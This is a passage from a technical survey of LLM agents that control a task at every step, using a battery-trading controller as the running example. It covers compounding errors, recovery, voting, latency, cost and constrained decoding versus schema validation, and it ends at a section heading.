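Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, show how much a simple correlation can exaggerate the effect of earlier failures. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, in the simulated household ALFWorld. It completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Because hard tasks produce more failures, they also ran a controlled test. They paused runs partway, inserted either failed actions that changed nothing in the household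 or, for comparison, neutral text of the same length, and let the model continue with the same number of actions left.

One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3–4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2–8.8. Neutral text also lowered the rate, and failures lowered it by only 1.9–3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three insertions, most of the drop came from the extra length. Self-conditioning therefore occurs in this setting, but its effect is much smaller than the raw gap between clean and error-filled runs.

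Designers can respond by keeping old material out of the prompt. In the running-sum test, showing a model only its most recent turns lengthened its runs. In *HIAGENT*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo divide each task into subgoals and replaced the details of each finished subgoal with a summary. On five kinds of task that typically need more than 20 steps, the average success rate rose from 21% to 42%. But deleting history can remove information the model needs. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software discarded its earlier reasoning. Designers of a battery controller can safely leave yesterday's wrong answers out of the prompt as long as each prompt includes the true charge from the battery's meter.

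### Errors that agents repair

The formula p^t also assumes that no error is ever repaired. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents repaired without help. Half of the repairs took at most two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though a few took dozens.

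Recovery varied by model. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Smaller models may do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and it didn't consistently notice and correct its mistakes.

If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, and repairs take no extra steps, the chance of ending a run without an unrepaired error becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^t. For p = 0.99 and r = 0.5 over 96 steps, this is 62%, compared with 38% without repairs. Partial recovery may not be enough where every error matters. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none.

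### Why imitation can go wrong quadratically

Long before language models, robotics researchers studied a more severe form of compounding error in imitation learning, where a program learns a policy by copying an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a small error rate in training can become a large one in use.

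A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver has few examples from the edge of the road, because the driver rarely goes there. When a small steering mistake takes the program there, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

Let ε be the program's chance of a mistake in the states that the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let 1 be the highest possible cost of a step. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with a chance of at most about ε at each. In the worst case, the program never gets back to familiar states and incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε. Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in earlier work, and in some problems the cost does grow this way.

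For 96 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 92, and the maximum possible cost is 96. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be about 1.

The extra cost is much lower if the expert could recover from the program's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If ε now measures mistakes in the states the program itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with T, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

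Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to lower the error rate in those states. The program drives, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the program trains again on all the data collected so far. This teaches the program what to do at the edge of the road. But DAgger can't make an unrecoverable mistake recoverable, so u is still large if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff.

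Total error need not grow quadratically with T, even without an expert on hand. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the program uses one policy throughout, the guaranteed limit on total error grows only linearly with T. If the expert acts partly at random, growth can still be quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable.

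These theorems don't directly predict how a general language model will run a battery, since it may not have been trained on recordings of an expert trader. But they do show that a long run is dangerous when mistakes lead to states that the controller handles badly and that even a good controller couldn't easily recover from.

### A million steps without an error

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a million-step task should produce about a thousand errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed a task of that length without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

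Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training for reasoning. It handled each move as follows:

1. A fresh call gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history.
2. The model returned one move and the resulting position.
3. The software discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted, since such answers were likelier to be wrong.
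4. The software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and passed the winning position to the next call.

Suppose the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and the votes are independent. If each vote is right with probability p, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting produces a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting takes at least three model calls per step, or more than three million in total.

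The result shows that long runs of model calls can succeed, but it depended on favourable conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into small steps beforehand. The position on the pegs was fully known, and two correct answers to the same step matched exactly, so the software could count matching answers. Errors also had to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice, but in the full run one unusual step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle.

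Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. The models were given only the current position on each call, so they could not detect the error later.

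Their remedy restores a little context when the votes disagree. The model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the software counts votes from these longer predictions. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few steps later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. On the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves to solve, o4-mini never succeeded with isolated steps and voting, but succeeded in 76% of runs with this method.

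Voting would help a battery controller with occasional slips, such as misreading a price. It would help less with the trading decision, because several power settings may be about equally good, and if the model misjudges when the evening peak will come, it may do so in every vote.

### What one mistake costs a battery

In the Towers of Hanoi test, one wrong move failed the run, and the planning tests described earlier were just as strict. For tasks scored this way, p^t is the right measure. A battery, however, earns money at every step, and a poor setting usually costs only a small part of the day's profit.

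Suppose the battery would make a profit of €16 by filling up at €0.08 per kWh and selling everything at €0.24. At one step the controller wrongly does nothing, so the battery sells 6.25 kWh later at €0.21 instead. The mistake costs 6.25 × €0.03, or about €0.19. A controller with 99% step accuracy makes about one such mistake a day, so it keeps roughly 99% of the profit. It has only a 38% chance of a day without any mistake, but the operator cares about the profit.

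The battery recovers easily because one step can change its charge by only 6.25 kWh. Even if it charges when it should have sold, its charge is only 12.5 kWh off, which it can correct in two steps, so u in the imitation-learning bound is small. u is larger during a price spike, when holding 6.25 kWh for one step at €0.90 per kWh and selling it later at €0.24 costs €4.13.

Repeated mistakes are the greater danger. Selling the full charge at €0.12 in the morning takes 16 steps, and costs €12 if the battery can't recharge in time to sell at €0.24 in the evening. At 99% accuracy, 16 independent mistakes in a row are almost impossible, but a single error about the day's prices could cause all 16. With per-step control, the model has a chance to correct that error at the next quarter hour, whereas an error in a daily strategy can last until the next revision.

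## Why is a model call at every step slow, and when does the delay matter?

To correct course at every step, the system must call the model at each one. A call can take several seconds, or minutes if the model reasons at length. Whether the delay matters depends on how much the world changes during the call.

### Where the time goes

When a model controls every step, each step involves several waits in a row. The request travels to a server, where it may queue behind others. The model then processes the prompt, handling many tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill. Next it generates its reasoning and action one token at a time, in a stage called decoding. Finally, the software carries out the action and waits for the result, which goes into the next prompt.

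Decoding is usually the slowest part of a model call. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), agents spent 71–98% of their running time on model inference, and decoding took 91.0–98.6% of that. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) likewise reports that the time to complete a request grew in proportion to output length and hardly depended on input length. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) timed DeepSeek's service at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, a 20-token action takes about a second, and 8,000 tokens of reasoning take more than six minutes.

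Other delays can dominate in some systems. Many agents that operate a desktop computer put the whole history into every prompt, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that reading it took up most of the time in their planning calls. Tools account for 16–37% of the total time on the three workloads in *SPORK* (2026), and for 13–48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). *JS²* (2026) reports that when many requests arrive at once, queueing replaces decoding as the main delay within inference.

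The slowest waits can be far longer than the typical one. On one web-browsing workload in *SPORK*, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. A controller with a deadline at every step has to allow for slow calls, for instance with a preset fallback action.

### Delay relative to the speed of the task

*The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses the term action age for the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. Dividing the action age by the step length gives the number of steps that pass in that time.

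For the battery, an 8-second call takes up less than 1% of a 15-minute step. If the battery should switch from idle to full discharge, the delay reduces the energy it delivers in that step by 0.056 kWh, worth about one cent at €0.24 per kWh. A robot controller running at 10 steps per second goes through 80 steps in the same 8 seconds. By then the obstacle in the model's observation may have moved.

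*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured this effect with 100 small computer games that can run at normal speed, run slowly or pause while the model works. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps rotating. The table shows how many games GPT-6 Astra passed at its highest reasoning effort.

| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9% |
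| Slowed down 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model works | 75% |
| Normal speed, with permission to write and run code | 31% |

More reasoning hardly helped when the games ran at normal speed. Going from low to the highest effort raised Astra's result from 8% to 9%, compared with 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't require quick reactions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% of the games at normal speed and 57% of the others. These models are from late 2026, so the weakness is current, even though models of the same generation have nearly perfect scores on the turn-based ARC-AGI-3 games.

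Code helped because it could act between the model's responses. On the rotating keyboard, Astra wrote a script that located the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The script is an executor, so using it moves Astra from per-step control towards strategy.

Slow servers are only part of the problem. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 web tasks and games. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% when the clock stopped during its calls and 14% when it kept running. In a further test, every model ran at a simulated 64 tokens per second, regardless of server speed, and Claude still completed only 30%.

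Speed alone doesn't make a controller reliable. Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured decisions instead of free text, answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. The slower GPT-6 Astra did so on 36%. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, against 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%, perhaps because people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. A slow controller can therefore be the better one when understanding the task takes longer than acting on it.

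Delay can also reverse the ranking of models. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot rescues objects from fire, flood and wind. Its score is the share of the objects' value that it saves, averaged here over the three hazards.

| Controller | Seconds per decision | Score, world paused | Score, world running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
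| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.8 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Fixed rule | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the world kept running during model calls, Claude had time for only five actions per run on average, while GPT-3.5 had time for eleven. In the study's best system, which scored 0.44, one model listed several targets in advance, the robot worked through the list, and another model checked the current action in the background. Part of the gain came from extra training on GPT-5's decisions, which alone raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.25 to 0.35.

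### The cost of a growing history

Repeated calls also cost money, and the cost grows faster than the number of steps if each prompt contains the whole history. Suppose every step adds n tokens. The prompt is n tokens long at the first step, 2n at the second and Tn at the last, so the total input over T steps is

n × (1 + 2 + … + T) = n × T(T + 1) / 2.

With 96 steps a day and 500 new tokens per step, the battery's controller sends 2,328,000 input tokens a day. Twice as many steps would need about four times as many tokens. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) lists GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens. At that price the input costs about $4.07 a day, roughly a fifth of the €16 the battery earns in the earlier example. The model's output costs extra.

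Caching can remove most of the repeated reading. The server keeps its internal results for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed, so the model processes only the new tokens, which total 48,000 over the day. *A Year in LLM Serving* reports that caching also shortens the wait for the first output token, mainly when prompts are long. But caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, and deleting the oldest entry at every step would change it each time. Tang and colleagues therefore removed old history in blocks.

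The alternative is to send only the current state and a short summary. If that takes 500 tokens, the day's input is again 48,000 tokens and costs about 8 cents, even without caching. The summary has to contain everything needed for the next decision.

### Real-Time Reasoning Gym

Most tests of agents don't penalize slow thinking, because the environment waits for an answer. Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym to remove that wait. Its three games move forward each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the software applies a fallback action.

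- In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. The fallback is to keep moving in the same direction.
- In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. The fallback is again to keep going.
- In Overcooked, the player prepares soup together with a scripted partner. The fallback is to stand still.

Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware. Wen and colleagues compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to write a sequence of actions that the software then carried out.

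They also built AgileThinker, which runs both models side by side. R1 reasons without interruption about a longer plan. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. R1's reasoning may be several steps out of date, but much of it is still useful, such as a warning that eating the nearest apple will trap the snake.

The table shows average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column shows the token allowance as time, at DeepSeek's measured speed.

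| Tokens per step | Approximate time | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed because it acted on old observations. In one example, the snake moved while R1 was reasoning, then crashed into a wall because it followed a plan for its earlier position. The reactive agent always answered in time but did badly when the games required foresight. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

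As the time column shows, these games were slow by everyday standards, with about three minutes per move even under the highest time pressure. At the same speed, the battery's 15-minute step corresponds to about 19,000 tokens, which lies between the two settings that allowed the most time. A 15-minute step is therefore ample for an 8-second call, but not necessarily for a model that reasons at great length on a slow service.

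Cutting R1's reasoning short didn't work. When the software stopped it at the token limit, the average score at medium difficulty was 0.01, because the interrupted model usually produced no useful action.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program that chose the actions. This worked well in Freeway when there was enough time, with scores of about 0.95 at 16,000 or more tokens per step. The game has few possible positions, so a standard search program can try every route. In Snake the programs never scored above 0.24. One looked only five moves ahead and missed traps beyond that. In Overcooked they scored between 0.37 and 0.58. One program left the cook idle with an onion when every pot was full, although it could have put the onion down and served a finished soup. Newer models may write better programs than R1 did in 2025.

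The main result also held when steps were timed by a real clock. With six minutes per step, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, ahead of both other agents in every game. But using two models doesn't always beat using one. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard versions of the games, the reactive agent slightly outscored AgileThinker in Freeway and Overcooked at 4,000 tokens per step, and the planning agent outscored it in Snake at 32,000. Using both helps most between these two limits, when there is time for some planning but not for a complete plan.

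### Training on games that don't wait

Models may handle time badly partly because developers train them in environments that wait. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested this idea by training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. The baseline model learned from games that paused for each answer. The researchers then made three changes, one after another:

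1. The games kept running during training, so a late answer counted as no action.
2. The software inserted each new state into the model's context while it was still reasoning.
3. Training began at a slow pace, with 1,600 tokens between updates, and gradually sped up.

The table shows the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake. "Familiar" tasks are similar in kind to those used in training, and the "new" task is a variant the model was not trained on. Fewer tokens between updates mean a faster game.

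| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + running games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice with running games produced the largest gain, about 48 percentage points on average. Seeing new states while reasoning helped mainly in the slower games, where the model had time to use them. The gradual speed-up helped more in the faster games, though it added only three points on the new task at the highest speed.

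How the models lost supports the researchers' explanation. On a new Frogger task with 50 tokens between updates, the baseline model never made a wrong move, but it lost every game because it was still reasoning when a car arrived. Another model, trained with a cap on its reasoning, always answered in time but lost 76% of its games through wrong moves. The model with all three changes won 69% of its games.

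Its advantage over the baseline can't come from knowing the games better, because both models practised the same ones. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from training in environments that wait for the model to act. How large that part is for frontier models is unknown, since the study covers one small model in two simple games and counts time in tokens. The gradual speed-up also works only in a simulator, because developers can't control the pace of the physical world.

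### Drafting actions in advance

Other methods keep the model in charge of every action but reduce the work per step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, used a small model to guess what a large one would do. Their system works in rounds:

1. The small model proposes up to two or three actions in a row, without written reasoning. Where the actions use tools, the software tries them in a copy of the environment.
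2. The large model works out its own action for each of the resulting situations, all at the same time.
3. The software keeps the proposals up to the first disagreement, where it uses the large model's action instead. If they all match, the large model's next action is a bonus step.

The large model therefore chooses every action that counts. A round takes β + D times as long as an ordinary step, where β is the wait for the large model and D is the drafting time, both measured as multiples of an ordinary step's duration. If a round completes c actions on average, the speedup is roughly c / (β + D). For example, completing two actions in 1.25 times the duration of an ordinary step makes the agent 1.6 times as fast.

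Before training, the small 0.6-billion-parameter model matched 2–25% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's actions. After training on that model's past actions, it matched 64–75%. Across four benchmarks and two large models, whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast, with no systematic change in success. A larger drafter matched more actions, but on some tasks the extra drafting time cancelled the gain. Adding five seconds to each tool call cut the speedup from 1.58 to 1.20 on one benchmark and from 1.20 to 1.02 on another. In one comparison, the large model also generated 16% more tokens because some of its work was wasted.

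This method shortens long tasks when the environment waits for the model's next action, but it doesn't speed up the response to a surprise, which still requires a full call to the large model. A battery controller can't work ahead in this way because the next real-time price doesn't exist yet.

### Shorter actions and a cheaper first choice

Shortening the text of each action also saves decoding time. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched agents' past output for phrases that recurred often and had predictable continuations, such as the fixed wording around a search request. They gave each phrase a single new token and trained the model to use it.

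Across two 8-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, this cut the number of action tokens by 3–27%. Success rates were higher than the unmodified model's in five of the six cases and slightly lower in the sixth. The measured speed gain was modest, at 18% more tokens per second than a ReAct agent in the best case and 0.4% to 8% more in the others. Performance collapsed when compression began to replace text that differs from task to task, such as the search query itself.

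A third approach uses a small model for most steps. In Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, the small model proposes an action, and the software calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the action's tokens. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold using 100 practice runs.

They tested it on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

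| Controller | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring at random | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

The combination made about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 as using GPT-5.2 alone, at little more than a third of the cost. Its success rate was slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. Even deferring at random brought most of the improvement. On a second benchmark, a grid world with a locked door, deferral raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

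Uncertainty tended to rise late in failing runs, when the history was already long, so the average prompt sent to GPT-5.2 was about a third longer than with random deferral. Piatrashyn and colleagues measured cost, not delay. A deferred step has to wait for both models, so deferral can lower the average time per step while making the slowest steps, the ones that miss deadlines, even slower.

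## What do constrained decoding and schema validation guarantee?

The controller can't use an answer that the parser can't read, however quickly the model produces it. Constrained decoding prevents unreadable answers while the model writes. Schema validation checks the finished text, and the software prompts the model again if the check fails. Both can ensure that every accepted answer has the right form. They differ in speed and, less obviously, in which valid answer the model gives.

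### A schema for the battery

Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that puts named values between braces. A schema for the battery's daily strategy could give its three fields these types and ranges:

| Field | Type | Allowed range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying price | Number with two decimals | €0.00 to €0.14 per kWh | 0.08 |
| Selling price | Number with two decimals | €0.15 to €1.00 per kWh | 0.20 |
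| Reserve | Whole number | 0 to 100 kWh | 20 |

A battery loses money if it buys at a higher price than it sells, and standard JSON Schema has no rule for comparing two fields. The schema therefore gives the buying and selling prices ranges that don't overlap, so every strategy that passes has a buying price below its selling price. The drawback is that the battery never charges on a day when every price is above €0.14.

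Per-step control needs only one field, the power, with a range from −25 to 25 kW.

### Masking, token by token

Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a checker, a program that reads text from left to right and tracks its place in the schema. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser for this. Dang, Song and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, turn a JSON schema into a finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that are labelled with tokens. The software then repeats the following for each token:

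1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The checker marks the tokens after which the text can still grow into a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token.

Suppose each digit is one token and the model has written "10" as the start of the reserve. The reserve can't exceed 100, so only a "0" or the end of the number can follow. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.7, "0" 0.1 and the end of the number 0.2, masking removes the "5" and rescales the others to 0.33 and 0.67. A model that would probably have written 105 will now probably write 10, which is valid but very different.

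Masking slowed generation by only 8% in Dang and colleagues' test. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that when only one token can come next, as in a field name, the software can insert it without running the model. But a model's tokens often don't line up with a grammar's symbols, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that forcing the model to split text in unusual places can significantly lower its accuracy. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so operators who rent a closed model can use masking only if the provider offers it.

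### Outputs that never finish

Ordinary masking guarantees only that the text so far can still be completed as valid output, and the model may reach its token limit before completing it. Dang and colleagues give the example of a tool call in which the model keeps opening new brackets. In their test, ordinary masking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time.

A higher token limit doesn't necessarily help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the share of outputs that satisfied the schema stayed well below 100% for every existing method tested.

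A better remedy is to count the remaining tokens and block any token that would leave too few to finish the output. With such a mask, Dang and colleagues got valid output every time, at a slowdown of 10% instead of 8%. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that such a mask never blocks a token that would still allow the output to finish in time. On the paper's schemas, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. If even the shortest valid output is too long, the software can report this before the model starts.

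The battery's three bounded numbers can't run on indefinitely. A free-text field for the model's reasons could.

### Checking the finished text and asking again

With schema validation, the model writes freely and the software checks the result. If a share v of outputs is valid and attempts are independent, getting a valid output takes 1/v attempts on average. That is about 1.05 attempts when 95% of outputs are valid and 100 when 1% are. The number of attempts has no upper limit, so a controller with a deadline needs a fallback action.

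Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. Its advantage is that discarding invalid outputs leaves the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. If the model writes one valid strategy twice as often as another, that strategy is also twice as common among the accepted answers. This holds only if every attempt uses the same prompt. Adding an error message to the prompt may help the model, but it also changes the probabilities.

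### How masking distorts the choice

Masking doesn't preserve these relative probabilities. Suppose a model begins its output with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. Without masking, it would finish validly only 10% of the time after A, but always after B.

If the software resamples until the output is valid, a valid output starting with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 on each attempt, and one starting with B has a probability of 0.4. A therefore begins 0.06 / 0.46 = 13% of accepted outputs. Masking allows A because at least one valid continuation exists, so it still picks A 60% of the time and then forces the model into a continuation it would rarely have written.

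Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, and the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000.

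To preserve the model's preferences, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would finish validly if it continued without constraints after that token. In the example, c is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Masking treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. c is usually impossible to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

### Remedies and their costs

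Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c from its earlier outputs. After each output, it calculates how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates of c for the next draw. The estimates converge on the true values, but often slowly. On some problems, 2,000 draws from Mistral-7B hardly brought the outputs closer to the model's own distribution. ASAp got 1,588 of 2,000 draws correct on one programming problem, where plain masking got 12, but only 69 on another, where plain masking got 363. The first draw uses plain masking, so ASAp does little for a controller that needs one answer per prompt.

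*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) speeds up rejection sampling instead. Its method, CARS, lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid outputs. After each attempt, CARS records every token that would have been invalid at each position in that output and removes their probability from later draws. Every accepted output, including the first, follows the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs.

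They tested this on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into database queries.

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs drawn per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Asking again until valid | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Preserving the model's preferences gained about five percentage points here but required generating 11% more outputs. Far more attempts are needed when the model rarely writes anything valid. In one test with Qwen models, no exact method produced 100 valid outputs within 2,000 attempts. CARS also avoids the most attempts when it draws many outputs from one prompt, but a battery controller's prompt changes at every step.

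*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation that takes less computation. A small add-on model, trained on 1,000 freely generated outputs per grammar, estimates c from the checker's current position and the candidate token. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the results were four to five times closer to the language model's own probabilities than those of plain masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking. In a small trial, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as this method to return its first valid output. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding good complete outputs, which requires access to the model and a training run.

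### Does a forced format harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether forcing a model to follow a format makes it reason worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, in which models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. Some later researchers attributed the drop to the token mask. Others, including the company dottxt, replied that the comparisons were unfair, or that the drop came mainly from differences between the prompts.

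Nguyen and colleagues tested these explanations by switching the mask on and off while keeping the prompt and the required format the same. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, one of which was used only to extract answers. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics, and joining the last letters of four or eight names.

The table shows accuracy on the four-name task. In the first arrangement, the model wrote its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in the next. In the second, it reasoned in ordinary text and then gave the answer in JSON. The mask also required the answer to have exactly four letters.

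| Model | Reasoning in JSON, no mask | Reasoning in JSON, mask | Free reasoning first, no mask | Free reasoning first, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Masking improved accuracy in every pair. Some of the gain in the JSON arrangement came from strict scoring, which counted correct JSON as wrong if the unmasked model wrapped it in a code block or put an explanation before it.

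After free reasoning, enforcing JSON alone made little difference to most models. Llama stayed at 53.6% with JSON alone, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the mask changed to "aady". Such a rule helps only if the right answer satisfies it. For example, the battery's schema would block a selling price of €1.20 even if a price spike justified it.

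Reasoning before the formatted answer usually helped. With the mask on, eight of nine models scored 0.5 to 12.4 percentage points higher on school mathematics when they reasoned freely first, and the ninth did equally well either way. Qwen3-8B was an exception on the four-name task. Switching from free text to JSON within one answer added fewer than 15 tokens in most cases, so a sensible default is to let the model reason first and mask only the final answer. The study used simple schemas and turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in the best models of late 2026.

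Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, if the prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same, masking can't make a correct answer that the schema allows less likely. Rescaling divides each remaining token's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability can't fall.

This result is compatible with the distortion described above because it compares masking with a single unchecked attempt, not with retrying. Suppose the right answer in the earlier example begins with B. A single unmasked attempt gives B 40% of the time, a valid A 6% and an invalid output 54%. Masking turns all the invalid outputs into A and leaves B at 40%. Retrying until the output is valid gives B 87% of the time. Masking is therefore at least as good as one unchecked attempt, but it can be worse than retrying, as it was for the database queries.

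### Legal calls that are still wrong

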